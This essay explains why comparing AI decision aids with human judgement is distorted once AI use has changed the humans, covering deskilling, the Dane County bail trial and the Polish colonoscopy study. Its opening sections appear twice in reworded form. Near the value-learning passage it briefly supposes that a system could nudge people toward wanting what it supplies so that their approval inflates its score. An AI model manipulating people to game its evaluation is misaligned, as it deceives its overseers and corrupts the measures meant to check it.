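# Comparing AI with human judgement after AI has changed the humans

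## What it means to compare AI with human decision-makers

People who evaluate an AI system that makes decisions, or advises those who do, usually compare it with human judgement. They ask whether patients, defendants or loan applicants fare better with the system than they would have without it. This question is manageable before the system goes into use, since plenty of people still decide unaided. It gets harder with every year of use, because the system changes the people who make the decisions.

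Suppose a clinic buys an AI to mark suspicious areas on chest X-rays. Three years later, the manager asks whether the clinic's doctors would do better without it. She can easily check the assisted readings against later diagnoses, but she needs to compare them with readings by doctors who work without the AI, and she has no such doctors. Nine of her twelve doctors last read an X-ray alone three years ago, and the other three, hired since, never have.

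A hospital manager could switch off her doctors' AI for a week and count what they miss. This would measure the *withdrawal baseline*, which is how people who are used to the AI decide without it. It is the right figure if she is about to cancel the contract. If she wants to know whether buying the AI helped patients, she needs the *never-exposed baseline*, which is how her doctors would decide today if they had never used it. She can't measure that by switching the AI off, because her doctors have already used it.

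*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes an informal workshop simulation in radiation oncology. Researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists, the staff who plan radiation doses, to draw up a treatment plan from scratch without the AI. The paper treats this as a vivid example of skills weakening through disuse. It may well be one, but a simulation with so few people is weak evidence. The exercise also uses the withdrawal baseline, which measures how people perform after the AI is taken away, so by itself it doesn't show how the same dosimetrists would plan if they had never used the AI.

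### One decision, two possible results

Statisticians describe the manager's problem in terms of *potential outcomes*. For any one X-ray, these are the diagnosis the doctor would reach with the AI's marks on the screen and the diagnosis the same doctor would reach without them. The effect of the AI on that X-ray's diagnosis is the difference between the two. But the doctor reads the X-ray only once, so only one diagnosis is recorded. The missing one is the *counterfactual*, what would have happened if the AI had not been introduced.

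Let Y(u, t) be the result on case u with the treatment, and Y(u, c) the result on the same case without it. The effect of the treatment is Y(u, t) − Y(u, c), but nobody can observe both terms. Holland (1986) named this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

There are ways around this, but each relies on an assumption. One is to try both conditions on the same thing, one after the other. Holland's example is turning a light switch on and off to learn what it does. This works only if the light behaves the same way at different times and the earlier trial doesn't affect the later one. Holland calls the second condition causal transience, and it holds for most light switches. A clinic that switches its AI off for a week also relies on it, but three years of reading X-rays with the AI's help might have changed how its staff read them without it.

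The other way is to compare averages instead of single cases. Suppose a coin toss decides, film by film, whether the doctor sees the AI's marks. The films read without the marks will then have, on average, the same share of hard cases and the same share of tumours as the films read with them. Their average result can therefore stand in for the average result the assisted films would have had without the AI. If doctors instead turned to the AI only when a film puzzled them, the assisted films would be the hard ones, and the AI would look worse than it is.

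*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge must decide soon after an arrest whether to demand cash bail or release the person on a signature. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly selected part of the hearings. Seeing it changed the judge's decisions slightly, raising agreement with the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points.

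### The unaffected-control assumption

Random assignment supplies the missing average only if the control cases show what happens without the AI, so the people who decide those cases must be unaffected by it. This requirement is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), under which the result in one case must not depend on whether other cases got the treatment.

In the Dane County trial, the assumption is that seeing a score in one case does not affect how the judge decides the next case without one. Ben-Michael and colleagues state this assumption and restrict their analysis to first arrests to make it more credible. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that it holds. The trial had a single judge, who saw the score in even-numbered cases but not in odd-numbered ones, and people like to be consistent.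 The judge might ignore the score even when it is available, so as to treat everyone alike, or might learn its patterns and apply them to the cases without it. Either way, the trial shows how a judge behaves when half the cases have scores, which may differ from how she would behave if all of them did. An earlier analysis of the same trial tested for such carry-over and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the researchers admitted the test may have been too weak to detect it.

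One fix is to randomise judges instead of cases, so that some judges never see a score. This prevents the scores a judge sees in some cases from affecting her decisions in others, but judges who see scores can still influence those who don't. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) describes a similar problem. Researchers can give a user in the control group a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one, but her friends still see what the algorithm picks and pass it on to her. Doctors who use AI can influence colleagues in a control group in the same way.

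### How the AI changes the people it is compared with

Researchers developed the standard trial methods for treatments such as drugs, where nobody expects the pill's existence to change the patients on placebo. Wang and Baiocchi argue that AI assistance is a different kind of treatment because the doctor receives it and the patient gets the result. The doctor also receives it repeatedly, so both her use of the AI and her work without it can change over time. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

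The most discussed way that AI changes people is through their skills. A doctor who has let the AI find the nodules for three years may miss one that she would once have spotted alone. This loss of unaided ability from using the AI is called *deskilling*. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, describes it as the loss, through disuse, of a skill the person once had, and notes that each decision to hand over the task may be reasonable. If the three doctors hired after the purchase never acquire the ability because they trained with the AI from the start, the term is *never-skilling*. Doctors may also learn from the AI's marks and get better at reading unmarked films, which is *upskilling*. Wang and Baiocchi call the evidence for deskilling nascent and regard even its measurement as an open question, so unaided skill may not have fallen.

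Institutions change as well. A clinic whose AI checks every film may stop paying for a second reader to catch the first reader's mistakes. A doctor as skilled as ever will then let more errors through on a day without the AI, because no second reader checks her work. Randomising within the clinic doesn't solve this, since assisted and unassisted doctors share the same rota and budget. Economists know the general problem well. Raji and Liu note that the results of randomised trials often fail to carry over when a policy reaches everyone, partly because the surroundings adjust.

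AI can also change people's preferences. Patients who have grown used to an answer within a minute may come to regard a careful reading that takes two days as poor care. Such a *preference shift* changes the standard by which people judge results, so they may judge the old way of working differently even if doctors' accuracy and everything else about it are unchanged.

### Unobservable and endogenous baselines

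People can easily confuse two complaints about the human baseline. One is that nobody can observe it. The other is that the AI helped to shape it, which makes it an *endogenous baseline*, a standard of comparison that the thing being evaluated has altered.

A baseline can be unobservable or endogenous without being both. If the clinic never recorded how accurate its doctors were in the month before the purchase, that figure can no longer be observed, but the AI did not influence it. If the manager switches the AI off for a week, she can observe the doctors' accuracy directly, but the AI will still have partly influenced the result. Counterfactuals are normally unobservable, and statistics has decent methods for estimating them. More data will not repair an endogenous baseline. Repeating the week many times would make the margin of error tiny, but the data, though accurate, would still describe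 the wrong people, doctors whom the AI has already changed.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Say the doctors found 80 of every 100 tumours before the AI came, and would still find 80 today had it never come. In the first month with the AI they found 84. Three years later they have grown careless with it and find 79, and when the manager switches it off they find 72. Her test shows the AI saving seven tumours in every hundred. Against the never-exposed baseline it is losing one. The worse the AI makes the doctors, the better it looks beside them, and a system that did nothing except wear down its users could pass this test. (Wang and Baiocchi give formal definitions of both differences here, the assisted result against the never-exposed one and the withdrawal result against the never-exposed one, among four effects of repeated use.)

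The error can also make the AI look less useful than it is. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a video platform, considers what happens if a new policy also affects the control group because the recommender learns from everyone's data at once. The control users then become more like the treated ones, and the measured difference shrinks. Similarly, if a clinic's unassisted doctors picked up good habits from assisted colleagues, the comparison could understate the AI's benefit. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard discount to results from a contaminated comparison without finding out in which direction the humans changed.

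### Why use people as the standard at all

Given these difficulties, it would be simpler to mark the AI's decisions right or wrong without comparing them with human ones, but for a great many decisions this isn't possible. It often is for chest X-rays, since a tumour eventually becomes apparent.

In bail decisions, only some mistakes can be observed. If a judge releases someone without cash bail and the police arrest him again, the release was a mistake. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody will learn what the man would have done if released without it, so a needless bail order can't be told apart from a wise one. We therefore can't calculate an overall accuracy score for either the judge or the algorithm. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a well-designed trial can still measure the difference in accuracy between the judge alone and the judge with the algorithm's recommendation, provided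 that the recommendation affects the arrested person only through the judge's decision.

In a made-up example, a judge decides 100 hearings without the score and 100 with it, assigned at random. Without it, she sets bail 30 times, and the police later rearrest 14 of the 70 people released. With it, she sets bail 35 times, and they rearrest 12 of the 65 released. Because the hearings were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. The second group has two fewer rearrests, so she must have set bail for two more of these people. The other three additional bail orders must have gone to people who would have stayed out of trouble. This gives the difference in needless bail orders between the groups, even though nobody knows the number in either. In the actual trial, the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions,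 and following it mechanically would have produced worse decisions than hers, with more needless bail. These are interim findings from one county, but a table of right answers could not have produced them.

The subtraction still can't settle whether preventing two crimes is worth three needless bail orders, and people would disagree about that even with perfect data. But an evaluator can check whether the AI does at least as well as those who already hold the job, under each of the weightings that people seriously defend. This is a *comparative standard*, a success test that an AI passes by doing at least as well as human decision-makers rather than by matching a correct answer. The test is modest, since an AI can pass it simply because people are bad at the task.

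Having no correct answers to check against is a deeper problem for a *value learner*, an AI system that infers what people value and acts on the inference. In one common approach, as *value learning in the absence of ground truth* explains, the system watches a person act and works out which goal the person seems to be pursuing. *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes imitating people from a more ambitious aim. A system that only imitates people can at best match them. The ambitious version tries to learn what humans care about in general so that the AI can pursue it better than they do, which means that acting like a human no longer counts as success. Steiner, in *Goodhart: Endgame*, argues that there are no true values to compare the learned ones with, because people are physical systems and several different accounts of what a person wants can fit the same facts about her. On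 this view, an evaluator can only compare one inferred set of values with another.

One may object that this shows only that true values are hard to find, not that they don't exist. I think the objection is philosophically fair, but it is little help to anyone who has to test a system, because they can't score it against true values that nobody can find.

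## What it means to compare AI with human decision-makers

People usually evaluate an AI system that makes decisions or advises decision-makers by comparing it with human judgement. They ask whether patients, defendants or loan applicants fare better with the system than they would have without it. This question is manageable before the system goes into use, because plenty of people still decide unaided. It gets harder to answer with every year of use, because the system changes the people it is being compared with.

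A clinic might buy an AI to mark suspicious areas on chest X-rays, and three years later its manager might ask whether the doctors would do better without it. She can easily check the assisted readings against later diagnoses. She also needs doctors who work without the AI for comparison, but all twelve of hers use it. Nine of them last read an X-ray alone three years ago, and the three who joined later never have.

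A manager whose doctors use an AI could switch it off for a week and count the misses. That would give her the *withdrawal baseline*, which is how people who are used to the AI decide when they lose it. She needs this figure if she is about to cancel the contract. If she wants to know whether buying the AI has helped patients, she needs the *never-exposed baseline*, which is how her doctors would decide today if they had never used it. She can't measure this by switching the AI off, because her doctors have already used it.

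*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes an informal exercise in radiation oncology in which researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists, the staff who plan radiation doses, to draw up a treatment plan from scratch without the AI they had been using. The paper treats the exercise as a vivid example of skills weakening through disuse. It may well be one, but a workshop simulation with a couple of people is weak evidence. The exercise also uses a withdrawal baseline, which measures how people perform when AI is taken away after they have worked with it. It doesn't show how the same dosimetrists would plan if they had never had the AI.

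### One decision, two possible results

Statisticians describe the manager's problem in terms of *potential outcomes*. Each X-ray has two, the diagnosis the doctor would reach with the AI's marks on the screen and the diagnosis the same doctor would reach without them. The effect of the AI on that X-ray is the difference between the two diagnoses. But the doctor reads the X-ray only once, so only one diagnosis is recorded. When the clinic uses the AI, the missing diagnosis is the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if nobody had introduced the AI.

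The effect of a treatment on case u is Y(u, t) − Y(u, c), where Y(u, t) is the result with the treatment and Y(u, c) is the result without it. Nobody can observe both results for the same case, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference.

There are ways around this, but each relies on an assumption. One is to try both conditions on the same thing, one after the other. Holland gives the example of turning a light switch on and off. This shows what the switch does only if the light behaves the same way at different times and the earlier trial doesn't affect the later one, a condition he calls causal transience. Causal transience holds for most light switches. A clinic that switches its AI off for a week to make the comparison also relies on it, but three years of reading X-rays with the AI's help might affect how clinicians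 read them without it.

The other way is to compare averages instead of single cases. Suppose a coin toss decides, film by film, whether the doctor sees the AI's marks. On average, the unmarked films will then have the same share of hard cases and of tumours as the marked ones, so their average result can stand in for the average result the marked films would have had without the AI. If doctors instead used the AI only when a film puzzled them, the assisted films would be the hard ones, and the AI would look worse than it is.

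*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge must decide at a first hearing whether to demand cash bail or release the arrested person on a signature. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the person will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly selected part of the hearings. Seeing it changed the judge's decisions slightly, raising agreement with the recommendation by about 5.6 percentage points.

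### The unaffected-control assumption

Random assignment supplies the missing average only if the control cases show what happens without the AI, so the AI must not affect the people who decide those cases. This is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which requires that the result in one case not depend on whether other cases got the treatment.

In the Dane County trial, the assumption is that the judge's decision in a case without a score is unaffected by the previous case having had one. Ben-Michael and colleagues state this assumption and restrict their analysis to first arrests to make it more credible. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that it holds. The trial had a single judge, who saw the score only on even-numbered cases, and people like to be consistent. The judge might ignore the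 score even when it is available, so as to treat everyone alike, or might learn its patterns and apply them to cases without it. Either way, the trial shows how a judge behaves when half the cases have scores, which may differ from how the same judge would behave if all of them did. Imai and colleagues tested for such carry-over in an earlier analysis of the trial and found none. But as Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Imai and colleagues acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

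One fix is to randomise judges instead of cases, so that some never see a score. This prevents the scores a judge sees in some cases from affecting her decisions in others, but judges who see scores can still influence those who don't. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) gives an example of this problem from social media. Researchers can give one user a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one, but her friends still see what the algorithm picks and pass it on to her. Doctors who work without AI can likewise be influenced by colleagues who use it.

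### How the AI changes the people in the comparison

Wang and Baiocchi argue that AI assistance is a different kind of treatment from a drug, which is not generally expected to change patients who don't take it. The doctor receives the assistance and the patient gets the result. Because the doctor receives it repeatedly, both her use of the AI and her work without it can change over time. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes.

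AI can change doctors by changing their skill. A doctor who has let the AI find the nodules for three years may miss one that she would once have spotted alone. This loss of unaided ability from using the AI is called *deskilling*. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, describes it as the wasting of a skill through disuse, and notes that each decision to hand over the task may be reasonable. If the three doctors who joined after the purchase fail to acquire the ability because they trained with the AI from the start, that is *never-skilling*. Doctors may also learn from the AI's marks and get better at reading unmarked films, which is *upskilling*. Wang and Baiocchi call the evidence for deskilling nascent and regard even its measurement as an open question, so it would be a mistake to assume that unaided skill must have fallen.

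Institutions change as well. A clinic whose AI checks every film may stop paying for the second reader who used to catch the first reader's mistakes. Even a doctor who is as skilled as ever will then let more errors through on a day without the AI than she did before the clinic adopted it, because no second reader checks her work. Randomising within the clinic doesn't remove this effect, since assisted and unassisted doctors share the same rota and budget. Economists know this kind of problem well, and Raji and Liu note that the findings of randomised trials often fail to carry over when a policy reaches everyone.

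AI can also cause a *preference shift*, a change in what people want or approve of. Patients who have grown used to getting an answer within a minute may come to regard a careful reading that takes two days as poor care. Because the shift changes the standard people use to judge results, they may judge the old way of working differently even if nothing about it has changed, including the doctors' accuracy.

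### Unobservable and endogenous baselines

Two objections to the human baseline are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody can observe it. The second is that the AI helped to shape it, which would make it an *endogenous baseline*, meaning a standard of comparison that has been altered by the thing being evaluated.

A baseline can be unobservable or endogenous without being both. Suppose the clinic never recorded how accurate its doctors were in the month before it bought the AI. That figure can no longer be observed, but the AI did not affect it. If the manager instead switches the AI off for a week, she can observe the doctors' accuracy, but it will still be partly an effect of the AI. Counterfactuals are always unobservable, and statistics has decent methods for estimating them. Repeating the week can make the margin of error tiny, but more data of the same kind will not repair an endogenous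 baseline, because the data describe doctors whom the AI has already changed.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Say the doctors found 80 of every 100 tumours before the AI came, and would still find 80 today had it never come. In the first month with the AI they found 84. Three years later they have grown careless with it and find 79, and when the manager switches it off they find 72. By her test the AI saves seven tumours in every hundred. Against the never-exposed baseline it loses one. The worse the doctors get on their own, the better the AI looks beside them, and a system that did nothing except wear down its users could pass. (Wang and Baiocchi define such differences formally, among four effects of repeated use.)

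Comparing AI with humans it has already influenced can also understate the AI's benefit. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on a video platform, considers what happens if the control group is also affected by the new policy because the recommender pools everyone's data. The control users then become more like the treated ones, and the measured difference shrinks. Similarly, if a clinic's unassisted doctors picked up good habits from assisted colleagues, the AI would be doing more good than the comparison showed. An evaluator therefore can't apply a standard discount to results from a contaminated comparison, and has to find out whether the AI made the unassisted humans better or worse.

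### Why use people as the standard at all

Marking the AI's decisions right or wrong would be simpler than comparing them with human decisions. This is often possible for chest X-rays, because a tumour tends to become apparent eventually, but a great many other decisions can't be marked this way.

When a judge decides on bail, for example, releasing someone was a mistake if the police arrest him again. But if the judge sets cash bail, nobody learns what he would have done if released without it, so a needless bail order can't be distinguished from a wise one. As a result, neither the judge nor the algorithm can be given an overall accuracy score. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still measure the difference between the judge alone and the judge with the algorithm's recommendation, provided that the recommendation affects the arrested person only through the judge's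 decision.

In a made-up example, a judge holds 100 hearings without the score and 100 with it, assigned at random. Without the score, the judge sets bail 30 times, and the police later rearrest 14 of the 70 people released. With it, the judge sets bail 35 times, and the police rearrest 12 of the 65 released. Because the hearings were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would offend if released. Two fewer people are rearrested in the second group, so bail must have caught two more of them. The judge set bail five more times, so the other three orders must have fallen on people who would not have offended. The trial therefore shows the difference in needless bail orders between the groups, even though the number in each is unknown. In the real trial, the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following it mechanically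 would have done worse than the judge, with more needless bail. Marking decisions one by one could not have produced these findings, though they rest on interim data from one county.

The subtraction still can't settle whether two crimes prevented are worth three needless bail orders. People would still disagree about that with perfect data. An evaluator can instead apply a *comparative standard*, which tests whether the AI does at least as well as the human decision-makers who already hold the job, rather than whether it matches a correct answer. The evaluator can apply this test under each weighting of the outcomes that people seriously defend. The test is modest, since an AI can pass it simply because people are bad at the task.

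Comparison is harder still with a *value learner*, an AI system that infers what people value and acts on the inference. In one approach, described in *value learning in the absence of ground truth*, the system infers a person's goal from their behaviour. According to *What is ambitious value learning?*, a system that uses this only to imitate people can at best match them. The ambitious version tries to capture what humans care about, so resembling human conduct no longer counts as success. Steiner, in *Goodhart: Endgame*, argues that people have no true values against which to check the learned ones, because people are physical systems and several accounts of what a person wants can fit the same facts about her. On this view, an evaluator can only compare one inferred set of values with another.

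A critic might answer that this shows true values are hard to find, which doesn't prove that they don't exist. That is a fair philosophical point, but testers can't grade a system against values nobody can find. They have to rely on people instead, and a value-learning system also gets its data from people. If the system has nudged them towards wanting what it already supplies, their behaviour will confirm its inferences and their approval will raise its score.

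## Choosing which humans the AI is compared with

Anyone comparing AI with human judgement has to say which humans. Doctors who have never used the AI, doctors who have just got it and doctors who have just lost it may all decide differently. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each the difference between two such groups at the same date. They write a person's history as a string of digits, with 1 for each decision made with the AI and 0 for each made without it, ending with today's decision.

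Let A be the average result today for people who have always had the AI (1, …, 1, 1). N, the never-exposed baseline, is the average for people who have never had it (0, …, 0, 0). F is the average for people who first get it today (0, …, 0, 1). W, the withdrawal baseline, is the average for people who had it for every decision before today but don't have it today (1, …, 1, 0).

The last column of the table uses the tumour counts from the invented X-ray clinic. It assumes that doctors given the AI for the first time today would find 84 of every 100 tumours, as the clinic's doctors did in their first month with it.

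| Effect | Formula | Question it answers | Invented clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | A − N | What if everyone used the AI on every decision, instead of nobody using it? | 79 − 80 = −1 |
| Immediate | F − N | What happens the first time people use it? | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Habituation | A − F | How do assisted results change as people get used to it? | 79 − 84 = −5 |
| Skilling | W − N | How does past use change unaided results? | 72 − 80 = −8 |

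The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect, because F cancels. In the clinic, a gain of four and a loss of five make a net loss of one. A month-long pilot measures roughly the immediate effect, so it would have made the product look good to this manager.

If the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, as here, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular retraining, or offering the AI only on cases where people are likely to find it useful. If the AI does harm at first and people then learn to use it well, they suggest practice sessions before people use it on real cases. They also recommend interviewing the users, because knowing whether each effect is positive or negative doesn't explain people's behaviour. For example, habituation can be negative because doctors accept whatever the AI marks, or because false alarms have led them to ignore it.

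The global effect can also shrink for reasons unrelated to habituation. Patients may become harder to diagnose, or doctors may gain experience, so that the AI helps them less. Both change the immediate effect, so the change in the global effect since the first day equals the change in the immediate effect plus habituation. To separate the two, an evaluator needs some people who start using the AI today, and a clinic where everyone started on the same day three years ago has no such people.

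### Why deskilling makes the AI look better

The manager who switches off the AI for a week measures A − W, which is not one of the four effects. But it follows from two of them:

A − W = (A − N) − (W − N) = global effect − skilling effect

For the clinic this is −1 − (−8) = 7. Deskilling makes the skilling effect negative, so subtracting it raises the AI's apparent benefit by the same number of points. The never-exposed baseline N cancels out of A − W, so the manager can't recover it from her test, however carefully she runs it.

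Upskilling causes the reverse error. Suppose doctors learn enough from the AI's marks to go from finding 80 of every 100 tumours to finding 88, with or without the AI. The switch-off test then measures an effect of zero, although the AI led to the eight extra detections. The doctors no longer need the product, so the manager might still be right to cancel the contract, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the product never helped.

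The test therefore has a limited use even when N is unknown. If the manager has good reason to think that the AI has not improved her doctors' unaided work, she can treat A − W as a ceiling on the global effect, or as a floor if she has good reason to think that the AI has not worsened that work.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of the doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied this rate at four Polish centres that were taking part in a randomised trial of AI in cancer screening.

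The centres began using the AI, which marks possible polyps on the screen, between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, whether a patient got it depended on the date, because the processor switched itself on for some days and off for others. This also applied to the patients in the study, who came for diagnostic colonoscopies outside the screening programme. The researchers compared roughly three months before the AI was introduced with three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies under the new arrangement so that doctors could get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

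Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648) on days without the AI and 25.3% (186 of 734) on days with it.

If 25.3% stands for A, 22.4% for W and the earlier 28.4% for N, the result with AI is 2.9 points above the withdrawal baseline and 3.1 points below the earlier one. The skilling effect is −6.0 points, and −3.1 − (−6.0) = 2.9, as the identity requires. A centre that had kept records only since the AI arrived would conclude that the AI helps patients, but it might conclude that the AI harms them if it also had the autumn's records.

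Neither conclusion is secure. Budzyń and colleagues estimate an odds ratio of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.02) for colonoscopies with the AI compared with those before its introduction. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the loss of 3.1 points is not statistically significant. The gain of 2.9 points is not statistically significant either. A simple calculation from the published counts gives a 95% range from about −1.5 to +7.5 points, though it ignores the fact that the same doctors worked on both kinds of day. Only the fall in unaided detection is statistically significant, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

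The study drew wide attention because there was so little other direct evidence of medical deskilling from AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found such evidence only in this study. In a comment that the journal published alongside the study, Omer Ahmad warned of a "quiet erosion" of fundamental skills, according to the medical magazine The Hospitalist.

### Doubts about the earlier rate

The 28.4% was recorded in autumn 2021, whereas the never-exposed baseline is a rate for early 2022. Nobody knows that rate, but it's easy to calculate how much the comparison depends on it.

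| Assumed never-exposed rate in early 2022 | Global effect | Skilling effect | A − W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% | −3.1 | −6.0 | 2.9 |
| 25.3% | 0 | −2.9 | 2.9 |
| 22.4% | +2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |

If about half of the fall had a cause other than the AI, the AI neither helped nor harmed patients. If all of it had another cause, there was no deskilling and the AI helped. The comparison with the withdrawal baseline is the same in every row because both of its figures come from the same three months. Unlike that comparison, the never-exposed comparison can be distorted by other changes between the two periods.

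In Poland, the share of men among the patients rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, and the median age fell from 62 to 59. Doctors find adenomas more often in men and much more often in people of 60 or over, so the first change would tend to raise the detection rate and the second to lower it. Adjusting for both made almost no difference to the odds ratio for unaided detection after exposure, which was 0.70 before adjustment and 0.69 after it, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. But researchers can adjust only for what the centres recorded, and for more than a third of the patients the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) considers some remaining confounding likely. She adds that the Polish paper leaves it unclear whether all the patients in the later group without AI were randomly assigned to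 it.

Poland also suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The centres used the freed capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas than those the centres would otherwise have seen. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may also have been tired or rushed. He also pointed out that new technology often brings new workflows, which the study did not measure.

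Rushing would probably have shown up in the withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor takes to draw the endoscope out while inspecting the bowel (it is unrelated to the withdrawal baseline). The researchers had no data on it. Zhou considers this an important gap because a change in withdrawal time could greatly affect detection.

Nineteen doctors is also a very small sample. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, said his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more through chance alone in so small a dataset, The Hospitalist reported. The study's results are uneven enough to take this seriously. Among the 14 male doctors, the rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which is not statistically significant. Among the five women, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. If the women had kept to their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about two percentage points instead of six. The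 two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the objections from Ahmad's comment and the journal's letters but stress a different one. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. For adenomas overall, this objection is weaker than it sounds. The average fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about a fifth, as did the detection rate. The count varies more from patient to patient, so the same drop is harder to distinguish from chance (p = 0.071). The figures for advanced adenomas are more reassuring, at 0.062 per colonoscopy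 before and 0.063 after, but they are based on only about 50 lesions in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a moderate decline.

The speed of the fall is also odd. Osmani asked whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had only changed their habits in a way that hurt them when the AI was off. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar, and suggest that doctors who over-rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. The skilling effect compares results, so it includes inattention as well as lost ability, and the identity holds whichever is the cause. However, the cause matters a great deal for predicting how fast doctors would recover.

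The Polish study also has smaller weaknesses. The centres used only one AI product, the doctors knew when it was on, and the detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can also lead to cancer. Other evidence from colonoscopy is less alarming or still accumulating. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats Okumura and colleagues' data as reassuring, and the Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* also examined how AI use affects doctors over time. The Polish evidence makes it reasonable to believe that unaided detection fell at these centres, but it is much less certain how much of the fall the AI caused, or whether the global effect is positive or negative.

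### What alternating days can measure

Even if the patients and workload had stayed the same, the Polish figures would only approximate the formal definitions. W is the average for people who had the AI on every decision until they lost it, but the Polish doctors had it for only 734 of the 1,382 later colonoscopies (53%). If their regular days without the AI kept them in practice, doctors who had used it every day might do worse than 22.4% after losing it.

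The 25.3% has a similar problem, since A requires people who have always had the AI. Doctors who have the AI every day might come to rely on it more and find fewer adenomas, or they might learn to use it better and find more, so the figure could be too high or too low.

The study also cannot separate the immediate effect from habituation. That would require results from doctors using the AI for the first time, but the researchers excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre. The exclusion was sensible for their own question, because a new tool can disrupt work for a few days, but it removed the cases closest to F.

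Wang and Baiocchi prove more generally that, in trials that randomise each decision separately, the usual comparison of assisted with unassisted cases gives a biased estimate of the global effect if results steadily improve or worsen with the number of past assisted decisions. Adding more decision-makers does not remove the bias. They propose the stepped double wedge design, which starts and stops the AI at different times for different people to estimate all four effects.

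### Control groups in earlier trials

Budzyń and colleagues also apply their results to the randomised trials that made AI-assisted colonoscopy look promising. Those trials treated colonoscopy without AI as ordinary care. But if doctors in the control group had also been using the AI on other patients, their unaided detection may already have dropped. The trials would then have measured something close to A − W and reported it as the benefit of adopting the AI.

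Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. If exposure to AI had lowered the control rate by six points, as the Polish figures suggest at face value, then by the identity six of the eight points would come from deskilling and the global effect would be two points. If the control doctors had never used the AI, or using it had not changed them, the global effect would be all eight points.

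Zhou replies that nobody can support the suggestion without examining the design of each trial, including whether the doctors who did the unassisted colonoscopies had used AI before. Zhou is right, and this would be worth doing. A trial that assigns some doctors to work with AI throughout and others to work without it is much less prone to the problem than one in which every doctor does both. How long the doctors have used the AI also matters, since a week gives them little time to change.

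In December 2025 the journal published several letters about the study, and Budzyń and two co-authors replied. They repeated that deskilling in control groups might exaggerate the benefit of AI, and pointed out that many observational studies had found no benefit. They also said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. It is therefore plausible, but untested, that deskilling exaggerated the benefit of AI in the earlier trials.

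### Matching the comparison to the decision

The evaluator should choose the comparison that fits the decision being made. A hospital considering whether to adopt an AI it has never used needs the global effect. Its doctors' current results provide the never-exposed baseline. It has to estimate A, the results its doctors would get after years of using the AI, from similar hospitals that adopted it earlier. A month's pilot would measure the immediate effect instead. If another hospital reports how much worse its own doctors do with the AI switched off, that figure is A − W, which deskilling may have inflated.

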